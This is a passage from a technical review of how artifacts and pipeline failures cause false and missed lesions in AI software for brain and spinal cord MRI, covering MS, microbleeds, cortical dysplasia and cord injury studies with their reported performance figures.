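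Safari, Eidex and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* that generative networks can add false structures or remove clinically relevant ones while the image still looks convincing. They cite work showing that this can happen when training rewards a network for producing images that match a target collection. The collections in the two correction studies come largely from healthy volunteers. If a typical clean image in the collection has no lesions, the network may treat a bright spot in the white matter as an artifact and remove it. A network may also create a false lesion by sharpening a faint ghost into a neat oval.

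Such a correction would also stop some of the radiologist's best checks from working. After a network removes most of the band that a ghost forms, the remaining spot is harder to recognise as an artifact. A radiologist who reviews a corrected scan therefore needs the uncorrected one beside it.

### From tumours to MS lesions

Metal and air are the least well tested of the common causes of artifacts. Wang and colleagues simulated only one of their effects, signal loss. They placed a dark, roughly spherical hole outside the brain, close to the tumour but not over it, and saw little effect until its radius reached about 35 mm. The program therefore tolerated missing tissue nearby, but the test didn't cover the bright patch that a dental brace could produce on FLAIR, which is the more likely source of a false lesion. None of the seven artifacts that Mielcarz and colleagues used represents metal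 or air.

Size is another problem, because most of the experiments on lesions concern gliomas, which are large enough for a program to get the edge wrong and still find the tumour. An MS lesion at the reporting threshold is so small that movement which only slightly blurs the border of a glioma can hide it completely. The average Dice scores also don't distinguish missed lesions from false ones. Mathai and colleagues saw both errors, mainly missed tumour, but didn't count the cases.

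None of the studies above ran the version of this experiment that would be most useful for MS follow-up. It would start with two clean scans of a patient whose disease has not changed. The researcher would corrupt only the newer scan, run the comparison software and count the lesions it marks as new. All of them would be false, so experts would not need to outline any lesions.

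## Errors found on patients' brain scans

Researchers who test a program on ordinary patients' scans can count false and missed lesions by comparing the program's mask with an expert's. But they have no artifact-free copy of each scan for comparison, so they have to judge the cause of each error by eye, and few do so systematically. Some also leave out the worst scans, so their error rates are probably lower than a hospital should expect. However, real scans include sources of error that are easy to leave out of a simulation, such as ear tissue that appears in the middle of the brain.

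### False lesions

The ear tissue error occurred when Maynord, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI*, tested four programs on FLAIR scans from a 7-tesla scanner. Most hospitals use 1.5 or 3 tesla. At 7 tesla, voxels can be as small as 0.5 mm, but distortion near the sinuses is greater and brightness is less even. The study had 138 participants, including 103 with MS, and reserved 77 scans for testing. Maynord and colleagues don't mention excluding any scans for poor quality.

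In one participant's scan, a wraparound artifact, probably from the ear, appeared as a bright patch over the cerebellum and the pons, which is part of the brainstem. Three of the four programs outlined the patch as a lesion, but the expert annotator left it unmarked.

Wraparound, or aliasing, happens because the scanner samples k-space in steps. If the steps are 1/L wide, the scanner records only waves that fit a whole number of times into the distance L. Moving a piece of tissue by exactly L leaves all these waves unchanged:

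exp(−i2πk(x + L)) = exp(−i2πkx) for k = 0, 1/L, 2/L, …

Two pieces of tissue that lie one field of view (L) apart therefore produce the same data, and the computer shows them on top of each other. The field of view is usually wider than the head, so only tissue beyond the edge of the picture wraps around to the opposite edge.

The 7-tesla protocol saved time by taking larger steps along two axes, by factors of 2.5 and 3. This makes L, the distance between copies of the image, smaller than the head, so the copies overlap. The computer separates them by comparing how strongly each of the 32 receiving coils picks them up. If the original field of view is 220 mm, a factor of 2.5 puts the copies 88 mm apart, roughly the distance from the middle of the head to the outer ear. Imperfect separation could then leave a faint copy of the ear on the pons. Maynord and colleagues don't explain the mechanism,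 but this would account for a patch in the middle of the head.

Position alone doesn't rule out a lesion there, because the silent new lesion that Wattjes and colleagues show was in the same region. Aliasing did little harm in Wang and colleagues' tumour simulations, but in MS a single patch of aliasing adds a lesion to the count.

SegFormer, the program that ignored the patch, is a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image to each other. Maynord and colleagues suggest that this ability helps to tell lesions from artifacts. But UNETR, the other transformer in the test, marked the patch, and one image isn't enough to show which design is more robust.

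The table gives the average number of lesions per test scan. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Program | Real lesions found | Real lesions missed | False lesions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LST-LPA | 25.2 | 8.0 | 748.2 | 3% |
| LST-AI | 29.3 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 67% |
| UNETR | 29.1 | 4.1 | 128.5 | 18% |
| SegFormer | 27.0 | 4.6 | 42.2 | 39% |

LST-LPA, the oldest of the four, calculates the probability of a lesion from brightness and position features that its developers chose by hand. It frequently marked the edges of the cortex, which are bright at 7 tesla, along with the choroid plexus (the tissue inside the ventricles that produces cerebrospinal fluid) and the septum pellucidum (a thin membrane between the ventricles). UNETR and SegFormer also occasionally marked bright cortex. Every brain has these structures, so a radiologist soon learns to expect such marks. In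 follow-up, they may also do less harm than a patch of wraparound that appears only on the second scan, because a structure that the software marks on both scans won't count as new.

The figure of 748 is so high partly because of the scoring rules. Maynord and colleagues counted any group of at least five voxels, which at this resolution is only 0.6 mm³, far too small for a radiologist to report. Also, some of the lesions counted as false for the transformers were real ones that the annotators had missed. LST-AI had an advantage because the annotators could start from its masks when they prepared the test reference, and Maynord and colleagues call its scores an optimistic upper bound. They did not count how many false lesions came from artifacts and how many from normal anatomy.

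### Missed lesions

Developers of new MS programs often compare them with LST-AI and SAMSEG. SAMSEG fits a deformable brain atlas to the scan and assigns each voxel to the most probable tissue class, including lesion. In *TimeLesSeg*, Caselles-Ballester, Martínez-Heras and colleagues (2026) ran both programs on T1 and FLAIR scans from four collections. Their description of the collections mentions no exclusions for image quality. They calculated a Dice score from lesions instead of voxels, which makes it similar to the F1 score. LST-AI had median scores between 0.67 and 0.75, and SAMSEG between 0.22 and 0.55. LST-AI's best score came from a collection whose reference masks were corrected versions of its own output, an advantage it also had at 7 tesla.

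FLAMeS does better than either, according to its developers. Dereskewicz, La Rosa and colleagues (2025) trained FLAMeS, an nnU-Net, on 668 FLAIR scans and tested it on 75 others from three collections. Its median Dice score was 0.74 and its median lesion sensitivity was 0.84, compared with 0.53 and 0.37 for SAMSEG. About 21% of the lesions that FLAMeS marked were false. Two raters who didn't know which program had made which mask both preferred FLAMeS in 15 of 20 scans. The developers still spend 5 to 10 minutes correcting a typical mask.

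Dereskewicz and colleagues excluded two scans because skull removal had failed and every program made errors on them. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing lesion networks, but a hospital's results depend on every processing step, including skull removal. The researchers chose the ten scans from their own hospital to represent different scanners and slice thicknesses, and do not mention movement or other artifacts.

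Most of the lesions that FLAMeS missed were smaller than 10 mm³, but it also missed some larger ones. A 10 mm³ sphere is 2.7 mm across, slightly below the size at which Danish radiologists report a new lesion.

| Test scans | Program | Found, 3–10 mm³ | Found, over 10 mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three collections | FLAMeS | 35% | 81% |
| All three collections | SAMSEG | 6% | 25% |
| The two collections with T1 scans | FLAMeS | 43% | 85% |
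| The two collections with T1 scans | LST-AI | 38% | 74% |

FLAMeS thus missed about one in five lesions above 10 mm³. Dereskewicz and colleagues don't say whether any of these lay near an artifact.

Small lesions are hard to find mainly because of the partial volume effect, in which a voxel that covers both lesion and healthy tissue shows a mixture of their brightness. With 1 mm voxels, roughly 320 voxels lie entirely inside a spherical lesion 10 mm across, filling about 60% of its volume. In a lesion 3 mm across, at most four do, and sometimes none, depending on where the lesion falls on the voxel grid. With 5 mm slices, which were common in the hospital group, no voxel lies entirely inside a 3 mm lesion, and even its brightest voxel is at least 40% healthy tissue.

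This mixing also removes most of the evidence that distinguishes a lesion from an artifact. A large lesion has a recognisable shape and extends across many slices, but a spot of a few greyish voxels has little more than a brightness and a position. A short piece of a ghost artifact or a trace of fast-flowing fluid can have the same brightness and position. A radiologist would look for the spot on a second sequence. FLAMeS uses only FLAIR, so it can't make this comparison, but misalignment between two sequences can't affect it either.

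Scores for small lesions also depend on the annotation rules. In two of the test collections, 3% and 5% of the lesions that FLAMeS marked were counted as false. In the third, 26% were, probably because the organisers had not annotated any lesion that was not clearly visible on at least two consecutive slices. Dereskewicz and colleagues would have accepted many of these unannotated lesions as real.

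Because small lesions and artifacts look similar, a program that makes fewer false marks often misses more lesions. Maynord and colleagues retrained SegFormer on coarser versions of their scans. With 1 mm voxels, false lesions fell from 42.2 to 9.4 per scan, but missed lesions rose from 4.6 to 12.5. At the coarsest setting, the program marked only 1.7 false lesions per scan but missed 25.6 of about 32 real ones. Dereskewicz and colleagues saw a milder form of this trade-off when they penalized false marks more heavily during training. The new version made fewer false marks but found fewer real lesions, and its F1 score was similar.

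Reducing false lesions doesn't always mean missing many more real ones. When Maynord and colleagues retrained UNETR with 1 mm voxels, false lesions fell from 128.5 to 37.7 per scan, while missed lesions rose only from 4.1 to 4.8. Most of the extra false marks at full resolution evidently did not improve detection.

### Microbleeds and Alzheimer's treatment

Microbleeds are traces of old blood, 2 to 10 mm across, that appear as dark spots on gradient-echo and susceptibility-weighted scans. The iron in them disturbs the magnetic field beyond the bleed, so the spot looks larger than the damage. The 2025 review *Cerebral small vessel disease lesion segmentation methods* explains that programs therefore count microbleeds and don't measure their volume. Veins, calcium deposits and the borders between air and bone produce similar spots.

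Veins are the structures most often mistaken for microbleeds. In *A Two-Stage Localization and Refinement Neural Network Structure for Data-Efficient Microbleed Detection*, Rau, Granert and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to tell them apart, which is to scroll through the slices and see whether the spot disappears after a few, as a microbleed does, or continues, as a vein does. This works well on thin slices. In *Deep learning-based detection of cerebral microbleeds on 2D T2\*-weighted GRE MRI*, Yang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used an older, more widely available type of scan, with slices 6.5 mm apart. The average microbleed in their data was 4.7 mm across, so many would have appeared on only one slice, and neither the software nor a radiologist could have followed them from slice to slice.

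Yang and colleagues trained and tested their microbleed detection program on scans from 758 patients at one memory clinic, after excluding scans with movement or technical faults. In the 153 test patients, it found 69% of the microbleeds and made 4.07 false marks per patient. It did best on microbleeds of 4 to 6 mm, finding more than 84% of them. When they processed the images to make dark spots stand out more, the program found seven microbleeds beyond the 1,484 it had already found, but also made 71 more false marks.

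Sensitivity was 63% both in the outer parts of the brain and in the deep structures, but only 38% in the brainstem and cerebellum. Yang and colleagues suggest that artifacts from the nearby skull base may explain the difference. They didn't test this, and a shortage of training examples from that region could have the same effect. If they are right, the artifacts responsible were present on scans that had passed a quality check.

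Rau and colleagues used two types of network. The first finds suspicious dark spots, and the second decides which ones are microbleeds. They had only 15 scans, containing 40 microbleeds, and repeatedly trained on 13 scans and tested on the other two. The first stage found 98% of the microbleeds but made 38 false marks per scan. The second stage cut this to 4.1 while keeping 95% of the microbleeds, or to 14.5 while keeping 97.5%. Both figures exceed the average number of real microbleeds, which was fewer than three per scan.

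The second stage also shows that correcting errors can cause new ones. Rau and colleagues trained it on the first stage's mistakes, which were often veins. It learned to treat nearby dark tissue as a sign that a spot was a false mark, which led it to reject three of the four microbleeds it missed. Another 2026 program, described in *A geometric-to-neural cascade for cerebral microbleed detection in susceptibility-weighted MRI*, avoids some false marks by excluding the cerebellum from its search, so it can't find microbleeds there. A radiologist who doesn't know this could easily take the absence of marks there as a negative result.

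Rau and colleagues list earlier methods that made between 1.42 and 107 false marks per scan, but the scans and patients differed too much to rank the methods by these numbers. *Attention-enhanced segmentation network for automated cerebral microbleed detection and burden assessment* (2026), which used 506 scans from several sites, names veins, calcifications and susceptibility artifacts as the main causes of confusion. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Rau and colleagues report how many false marks each cause produced, so the share from artifacts is unknown.

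Counting errors matter more now that Alzheimer's disease can be treated with antibody drugs that clear amyloid protein from the brain. These drugs can cause amyloid-related imaging abnormalities, which *From Lesion to Decision* (2025) divides into swelling, seen as bright areas on FLAIR, and bleeding, seen as dark spots. Doctors count microbleeds before treatment to decide who can have the drug, then scan patients regularly for new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a few false marks could move a patient into another risk category.

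Xie, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Monitoring of ARIA‐H in Real‐World Patients Receiving Anti‐Amyloid Therapy*, tested their own monitoring program on 49 patients. Some of the researchers work for Siemens. The program counts the microbleeds on each scan and raises an alarm if there are more than on the previous scan or the one before treatment. Over 124 follow-up scans, it caught 14 of the 15 bleeding events that the radiologist had identified. It also raised 42 false alarms, so only a quarter of its alarms were correct. The short conference report mentions no exclusions for image quality and doesn't give the causes of the false alarms.

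The counting rule, which flags a scan with more marks than the previous one, probably causes many of the false alarms. If a program makes an average of one false mark per scan, at random each time, the newer scan will have more marks than the older one in about 35% of comparisons for patients without new bleeding. In Xie and colleagues' study, 39% of the follow-up scans without an event produced false alarms. Under this rule, false alarms come from marks that appear on some scans and not others, so a calcium deposit that the program marks every time does no harm. The rule can also miss a real event, because the total stays the same if the program finds one new microbleed but overlooks an old one.

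Susceptibility causes different errors in stroke and after tumour surgery. Displaced signal near the skull base can imitate a fresh stroke on a diffusion scan. A radiologist can check the diffusion map calculated from the same scan, where a real stroke is normally dark. After tumour surgery, blood in the cavity can be bright on T1 scans even before the contrast injection, so a program that receives only the scan after the injection may mistake the blood for remaining tumour. Air and metal plates can also hide remaining tumour. These errors are inferred from the physics, which can't establish how often lesion software makes them.

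### Errors from earlier steps

Sometimes the lesion network works properly but gets bad input from another program. In *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm*, Esmeraldo, Chambers and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in MELD Graph, a free program that looks for focal cortical dysplasia. This malformation of the cortex causes epilepsy and is often too subtle for radiologists to notice. Finding it matters because surgery can cure up to 70% of patients when drugs don't work.

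Before MELD Graph runs, FreeSurfer draws one surface along the border between white matter and cortex and another along the outside of the brain, and treats everything between them as cortex. MELD Graph analyses measurements of the cortex at each point, such as thickness, folding and brightness, rather than the image itself, and marks clusters of points that look abnormal. If FreeSurfer draws the inner surface too far out, it labels abnormal cortex as white matter, and the measurements no longer describe the lesion.

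Esmeraldo and colleagues ran MELD Graph on scans from 120 patients with dysplasia and 121 controls without it, drawn from two public collections. They had excluded one patient because FreeSurfer repeatedly failed and 15 whose lesions lay outside the part of the brain that MELD Graph covers, but they kept poor-quality scans. MELD Graph found the lesion in 82 patients (68%), marked only the wrong place in 19, and marked nothing in the other 19. It also marked something in 69 of the 121 controls, and in one of them the marked area was a real stroke.

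Two radiologists then checked the surfaces and recorded a failure if these left out more than 5 mm of brain tissue or at least half of the lesion. The surfaces failed in 4 of the 19 cases with no mark, and at 7 of the 28 false clusters in patients and 14 of the 88 in controls. Most errors therefore occurred where the surfaces were good enough. Dysplasia that showed up better on FLAIR than on T1 was harder for MELD Graph to find, probably because the program relies mainly on T1.

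The radiologists corrected the faulty surfaces by hand and ran MELD Graph again with the same settings to test whether the surfaces had caused the errors. Because only the surfaces changed, this was close to a controlled experiment, which most studies of real scans lack.

| Group | Cases corrected | Main result | False clusters before | False clusters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a missed lesion | 6 | 4 lesions found | 2 | 4 |
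| Controls with a false cluster | 8 | Original false cluster gone in 6 | 11 | 6 |

The correction recovered four lesions. Adding these to the 82 detected originally raises sensitivity from 68% to 72%. But false clusters in the six patients doubled, and only two of the eight controls had no marks afterward. The radiologists knew where each lesion was when they redrew the surfaces, so an automatic correction would probably recover fewer.

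Poor image quality only partly explained the faulty surfaces, which were slightly more common on worse T1 scans (correlation −0.19). Often the lesion itself caused the failure, because FreeSurfer needs a clear border between grey and white matter and dysplasia typically blurs it. Lesions that were easy for a human to see were more likely to disrupt the surfaces. In one patient, the radiologists gave the dysplasia the highest possible visibility score on FLAIR, yet FreeSurfer placed most of it outside the cortex and MELD Graph marked nothing.

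MELD Graph's automatic quality check removed only three of the 241 people. It flags extreme values across large regions, so it can detect a failed reconstruction but not a local error of a few millimetres. A reviewer can see such errors by overlaying the reconstructed surfaces on the image, but Esmeraldo and colleagues consider this too slow and unfamiliar for most clinicians.

### Retraining on local scans

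Rau and colleagues recommend that hospitals retrain networks on their own scans. They had found that sensitivity fell when they included scans with a different resolution, and they left out five of the 20 available scans for that reason. Hindsholm, Langkilde and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal deep learning-based segmentation of multiple sclerosis lesions*, tried local training on a much larger scale in Copenhagen. They used routine scans of 537 MS patients from 15 types of scanner, with 470 patients for training and 67 for testing. Everyone in an earlier cohort who had a previous scan was eligible, and the paper reports no further selection by image quality.

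Automated outlining of all lesions on a scan worked fairly well. A standard nnU-Net that used one FLAIR scan had an average Dice score of 0.665, and LongiSeg, a version that also uses the previous scan, reached 0.684. Both had a precision of 0.90, so false lesions were fairly rare despite the mixture of scanners. Missed lesions were the larger problem, with a sensitivity of 0.63 for nnU-Net and 0.68 for LongiSeg. Comparing a scan made of thick slices with a three-dimensional one did not lower the score significantly, although only 18 test patients had such a pair.

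Hindsholm and colleagues also trained LongiSeg on a Slovenian collection, which gives a rough idea of how much local training helps. On Slovenian test scans, the Slovenian model had a Dice score of 0.757 and the Danish model 0.666. The Danish model was slightly more precise (0.92 against 0.88) but found fewer lesions (0.64 against 0.76). Part of the gap may have other causes, because the Slovenian model also used T1 scans and was trained on labels from the same annotators who set the test reference.

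Finding new lesions was much harder. Only 65 of the 470 training patients had any, and the model trained on them had an average Dice score of 0.26 in 22 test patients with new lesions, eight of whom had only one. It found an average of 40% of each patient's new lesions, and 43% of its marks were correct. Human experts don't agree very well on this task, and their Dice scores with each other ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 in the public MSSEG-2 collection.

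Local data gave no clear advantage. Hindsholm and colleagues trained a second model on 29 MSSEG-2 patients from other hospitals, and it did about as well as the local model on the Danish test scans. A third model, trained on both groups, was not significantly better. With so few test patients, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but nothing suggests that another few dozen local cases would solve the problem.

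The paper reports that the local model produced no outline in 10 of the 22 patients, but also that each of the three models flagged at least 68% of the 22 as having new lesions, which would be 15 patients. Both can be true only if the ten failures include patients in whom the model marked something other than the real new lesion. These patients would count as correctly flagged even though the mark was wrong, and a radiologist who rejected the mark would still have to find the lesion unaided.

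Hindsholm and colleagues added 58 stable patients to test how well the models could distinguish patients with new lesions from stable ones. Of the patients the models flagged, between 34% and 46% had new lesions. When a model flagged nothing, it was right in 84% to 91% of cases, but 73% of the patients in this test were stable. New lesions were twice as common in this test as in the original cohort, where 74 of 537 patients had one, so an even larger share of the flags would be false in everyday use.

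## Errors found on patients' spinal cord scans

Spinal cord lesions are important evidence in diagnosing MS. Doctors have to show damage in more than one part of the nervous system, and Wattjes and colleagues say that two cord lesions can be enough to show this in a patient who has got steadily worse for at least a year. In older patients and people with vascular risk factors, they strongly recommend finding at least one cord lesion, along with other evidence, before diagnosing MS. A false lesion in the cord could therefore contribute to a false diagnosis. It is less likely to change the treatment of someone who already has MS, because Wattjes and colleagues don't recommend routine follow-up scans of the cord.

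### Bright fluid around a thin cord

An adult's spinal cord has a cross-section of 67 to 101 mm² in the neck, according to *Imaging of the Spinal Cord in Multiple Sclerosis*, so a round cord would be 9 to 11 mm across. Sagittal slices, which run from front to back along the length of the body, are often 3 mm thick, so three or four cover the cord's width. The outer slices contain both cord and fluid, which is bright on T2-weighted scans. FLAIR suppresses the bright signal from fluid in brain scans, but it isn't part of the cord protocol that Wattjes and colleagues recommend.

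Very little fluid is enough to make a voxel as bright as a lesion. Walsh, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *LesionSCynth*, measured 847 cord lesions on sagittal T2 scans and found them on average only 17% brighter than the surrounding tissue. If pure cord has a brightness of 1 and fluid is three times as bright, a voxel containing a fraction f of fluid has a brightness of 1 + 2f. It reaches the average lesion's 1.17 when f = 0.085, which in a slice 3 mm thick is a layer of fluid about a quarter of a millimetre deep.

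The sharp border between cord and fluid also causes ringing. The scanner records waves only down to a length of about two voxels, but reproducing a perfectly sharp edge would require infinitely short ones. Without them, the reconstructed brightness ripples on both sides of the edge. If the brightness jumps by h at the edge, the cord appears too dark by 0.09h one voxel in from the edge and too bright by 0.05h two voxels in, and the ripples then fade. If the fluid is three times as bright as the cord, h is twice the cord's brightness, so the bright ripple is 10% brighter than the cord, well within the range of real lesions. With voxels 0.7 mm wide, this ripple forms a thin line about 1.4 mm inside the cord. The line runs parallel to the edge, which helps a radiologist recognise it, but a short piece of it can look like an elongated lesion.

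Movement is harder to avoid in spinal cord scans than in head scans. The review *Advances in spinal cord imaging in multiple sclerosis* lists breathing, the heartbeat, pulsing fluid and blood flow as causes of artifacts, and swallowing moves the throat directly in front of the cord. The cord is also long, so a detailed scan takes time. *Pre-contrast T1-weighted imaging of the spinal cord may be unnecessary* lists motion artifacts and abandoned examinations among the consequences of long scans. Wattjes and colleagues advise technicians to use saturation blocks, extra pulses that remove the signal from tissue in front of the spine. These reduce ghost images from the throat and large blood vessels, but the pulsing fluid around the cord can still cause artifacts.

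### The second sequence

Because of these artifacts, Wattjes and colleagues ask for at least two sagittal sequences. One is T2-weighted, and the other is either a proton-density scan, which can show lesions with more contrast against the cord, or STIR (short tau inversion recovery). STIR uses an inverting pulse, as FLAIR does, but times it to remove the signal from fat instead of fluid. Wattjes and colleagues also recommend axial slices, which cut across the cord, at least wherever the sagittal images show a suspected lesion.

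STIR is more sensitive to lesions than an ordinary T2 scan, but it also shows more false lesions caused by flowing fluid. *Neuroimaging features in inflammatory myelopathies* therefore advises radiologists to read STIR together with another T2-weighted scan. Wattjes and colleagues don't recommend combining STIR and proton density scans without a T2 scan, since both are prone to artifacts.

A radiologist who sees a bright spot on STIR looks for it at the same level on the T2 scan. False brightness from flow depends on the timing of the pulses and the heartbeat, so it often fades or moves on the T2 scan. An axial slice shows whether the spot lies inside the cord or is fluid at its edge. Ringing is harder to identify by comparing sagittal scans, because two with the same voxel size can have the same ripple in the same place. An axial scan or a different voxel size will move the ripple.

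The check can also reject real lesions. STIR is better at showing diffuse lesions, according to *Spinal cord imaging in multiple sclerosis*, and some of these may be barely visible on T2. Walsh and colleagues' experts had other sequences available when they marked lesions, and they accepted some that were no brighter than their surroundings on the sagittal T2 scan, in some cases because the lesion was clearer on another sequence. A program that receives only the T2 scan has little chance of finding such a lesion. None of the cord programs below combines two sequences, so the radiologist still has to do this check.

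### A program for the whole cord

*Automatic segmentation of spinal cord lesions in MS* (Naga Karthik, McGinnis and colleagues, 2025) used 2,167 axial T2 scans from 582 patients in Munich, New York, Boston and San Francisco. The 317 Munich patients had two examinations each, and each examination covered the whole cord in three blocks. The American scans covered mainly the neck or the neck and upper chest.

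They trained an nnU-Net to outline the cord and its lesions together, as one region inside another. Because the cord is much larger than any lesion, they expected it to give the network clearer feedback early in training. They also tried joining the three blocks into one image, straightening the cord by computer, and using a three-dimensional network. None of these changes beat the simplest version, which processes one original slice at a time and had a median Dice score of 0.72. Straightening reduced the score most, from a median of 0.72 to 0.53 in the three-dimensional network trained on joined scans. It shrinks lesions on the inside of a bend and enlarges those on the outside. However, the simplest version can't check whether a spot continues on the next slice, which is a drawback for recognising artifacts.

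The final program was trained on scans from 254 Munich patients and all 153 New York patients. None of its training scans came from Boston or San Francisco. The table compares it with an older model from the Spinal Cord Toolbox, a free software package. That model comes from *Automatic segmentation of the spinal cord and intramedullary multiple sclerosis lesions* (2018).

| Test scans | Model | Dice score | Lesion precision | F1 score | Average error in lesion count |
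|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Older | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.93 |
| Munich | New | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.62 |
| Boston | Older | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 3.45 |
| Boston | New | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 3.00 |
| San Francisco | Older | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 3.22 |
| San Francisco | New | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.69 |

The new program is clearly better, mostly because the older one missed so many lesions, but the new program's lesion counts are still unreliable. The 126 Munich examinations contained about 450 lesions, or 3.6 each, and the program's count was off by an average of 1.6 per examination. That average understates the mistakes because a missed lesion and a false one cancel out in the count.

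Some of the Munich patients have no cord lesions. For these patients, Naga Karthik and colleagues gave the program a Dice score of 1 if it correctly marked nothing and 0 if it marked anything. This is sensible because the diagnosis can depend on whether the cord has any lesions, but it makes the averages hard to compare with those from studies that exclude such patients.

Detection depended more on a lesion's size than on its position. The program found up to 90% of lesions larger than 50 mm³ and about 60% of those between 10 and 50 mm³. It was less reliable on smaller ones, which the developers say are often hard to distinguish from artifacts. A spherical lesion of 50 mm³ is 4.6 mm across, nearly half the width of the cord. The program detected lesions about equally well in the neck and upper chest and slightly less well in the lowest part of the cord. Artifacts may contribute to that difference.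 In *3D-Fast Gray Matter Acquisition with Phase Sensitive Inversion Recovery Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, readers saw more artifacts at the lowest levels, especially in larger patients, although that study used a different sequence and described the artifacts as minor. Naga Karthik and colleagues don't report how many false marks came from artifacts.

Programs have scored much higher on easier tests. Polattimur, Yıldırım and Dandıl (2025), in *Fractal-Based Architectures with Skip Connections and Attention Mechanism*, reached a Dice score of 0.91 for lesions in the neck. They used 231 slices from one scanner, fewer than three per patient, chosen because they considered them suitable. A program given only selected slices has few chances to mark an artifact elsewhere in the cord as a lesion.

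### Correcting a program's drafts

Two raters made the reference masks in Munich with the help of a network. They first outlined lesions in some of the patients, a network trained on these outlines drafted masks for the others, and the raters corrected the drafts. This made it feasible to annotate so many scans. But a rater who corrects a draft may accept a doubtful mark or overlook a lesion that the draft left out, and the final program would then learn these errors. The program would also have an advantage in the Munich tests, as LST-AI had in some of the brain tests, because the test masks came from the same process.

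Raters in Boston and San Francisco outlined the lesions by hand, without drafts. The new program's Dice score was about 0.1 lower there than in Munich, but its F1 score was similar in Boston and slightly higher in San Francisco. The drafts therefore don't seem to explain its ability to find lesions. The Dice scores are harder to interpret because the scanners and patients also differed.

Reference masks drawn by hand can also be wrong. Benveniste, McGinnis and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal tracking of multiple sclerosis lesions in the spinal cord*, cite earlier work in which experts' lesion counts varied by up to 50%. Only examining the tissue after death could confirm which lesions were present.

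### Synthetic lesions

Annotation is so slow that it limits how many hospitals can train their own program. For LesionSCynth, one of six experts marked the lesions on each of 324 sagittal scans, and a senior neurologist then checked every mask with the help of a network's suggestions. Walsh and colleagues wanted to know how much of this work synthetic lesions could replace.

Their method takes the shape of a real lesion, changes it slightly, places it at a random height in a cord without lesions and brightens the tissue inside the shape by an amount drawn from the range measured in real lesions. They also made the centre brighter than the rim and blurred the result, which looked more realistic but didn't improve the trained network.

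Adding synthetic lesions helped when only 17 real scans with lesions were available for training. At a setting that allowed an average of one false mark per scan, a network trained on those scans alone found 42% of lesions, and one also trained on synthetic lesions found 52%. With 145 real scans, the network trained with synthetic lesions and the best one trained without them both found 59%. Training on synthetic lesions alone worked poorly compared with training on real ones.

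The paper's main comparison is less secure. Synthetic lesions raised the score, which averages sensitivity over five permitted rates of false marks, from 0.46 to 0.52. But Walsh and colleagues used the test scans themselves to choose the best of four settings for each network. When they chose the setting on separate scans, as a hospital would have to, the scores were 0.44 and 0.46, and the difference was not statistically significant.

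The method also teaches the network little about the edge of the cord, where fluid causes the most confusion, because Walsh and colleagues cut off the synthetic lesions one voxel inside the border to keep fluid out of them. The method does not add any artifacts either, so the training data include more kinds of lesion but no new examples of what the network should ignore.

They also compared their networks with two Toolbox models on 100 sagittal scans from a French trial with 20 readers. They counted a lesion as found if a mark touched at least one of its voxels.

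| Model | Lesions found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older Toolbox model | 41% | 55% |
| Newer Toolbox model | 79% | 42% |
| LesionSCynth, 17 real scans with lesions | 79% | 53% |
| LesionSCynth, 145 real scans with lesions | 81% | 56% |

The newer Toolbox model found almost twice as many lesions as the older one, but more than half of its marks were false. LesionSCynth had an advantage because many of its training scans came from the same French registry as the test scans, and the same neurologist had checked both sets. The percentages also depend on the lenient matching rule used by Naga Karthik and colleagues, who required a 10% overlap with the real lesion, while the 2018 paper required more than 25%.

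### Matching lesions between two scans

When doctors repeat a cord scan, software has to match the lesions on the new scan to those on the old one. The cord bends with the neck, so the shifts and rotations that align two brain scans aren't enough to align two cord scans. Benveniste and colleagues tested five ways of matching lesions in 34 patients from five Canadian hospitals, each scanned twice, a year apart. They used a recent Toolbox model to mark the lesions.

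The best method warped the second scan onto the first and matched any two lesions that overlapped at all. In the nine test patients, it found 23 of the 24 correct links and made no false ones. When the researchers used hand-drawn masks instead, it found 29 of the 35 correct links.

The scans show two typical failures. In one patient, a lesion appeared on slice 6 of the first scan and slice 7 of the second, so the two masks didn't touch. The slices are 3 mm thick, so a small shift to the side is enough to cause this error. A follow-up program that matches lesions only if their masks touch would report that one lesion had disappeared and a new one had formed. In the other patient, the model split a single lesion in two on the first scan, and one of the pieces had no match on the second.

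A method that compares position and size without aligning the scans avoids this problem but can link different lesions as if they were the same one. With the hand-drawn masks, it made nine false links. Such a link could hide a new lesion by treating it as an old one. The experts judged only the links between lesions already marked, so the study did not assess false or missed lesions.

### Metal implants and injured cords

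Susceptibility artifacts should be strongest after spinal surgery, when screws and rods sit close to the cord. Most of the available evidence comes from patients with cord injuries, whose lesions are often much larger than MS lesions. In *SCIseg*, Naga Karthik, Valošek and colleagues (2024) describe a Toolbox program of the same name for such lesions. They used 231 T2 scans from 191 patients in Zürich, Colorado and Paris, and they report that 149 of the patients had metal hardware.

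SCIseg had an average Dice score of 0.92 for the cord and 0.61 for the lesion. It outlined the cord in every test scan, including some in which older programs found nothing. The lesion score averaged 0.74 in Colorado but 0.51 in Zürich, where it also varied much more between patients. Naga Karthik and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to severe metal artifacts in several Zürich patients and partly to the varied appearance of injuries at different stages.

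The presence of metal can't be the whole explanation, because all 80 Colorado patients had it and only 61 of the 97 in Zürich did. The amount of metal near the lesion may matter more, but the paper doesn't separate the results by implant. The two hospitals also used different scan orientations.

Results for the next version support the same conclusion. *SCIsegV2* (Naga Karthik, Valošek and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 75 scans. On the Colorado scans, every model listed had an F1 score of at least 0.91. On scans taken at two other hospitals, soon after injury and before surgery, scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.80. Fresh injuries are only slightly brighter than healthy cord, which seems to have caused more errors than metal did. The comparison is weak, though, because those two hospitals contributed only 16 patients and this paper describes the Colorado group as a mixture of patients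 before and after surgery.

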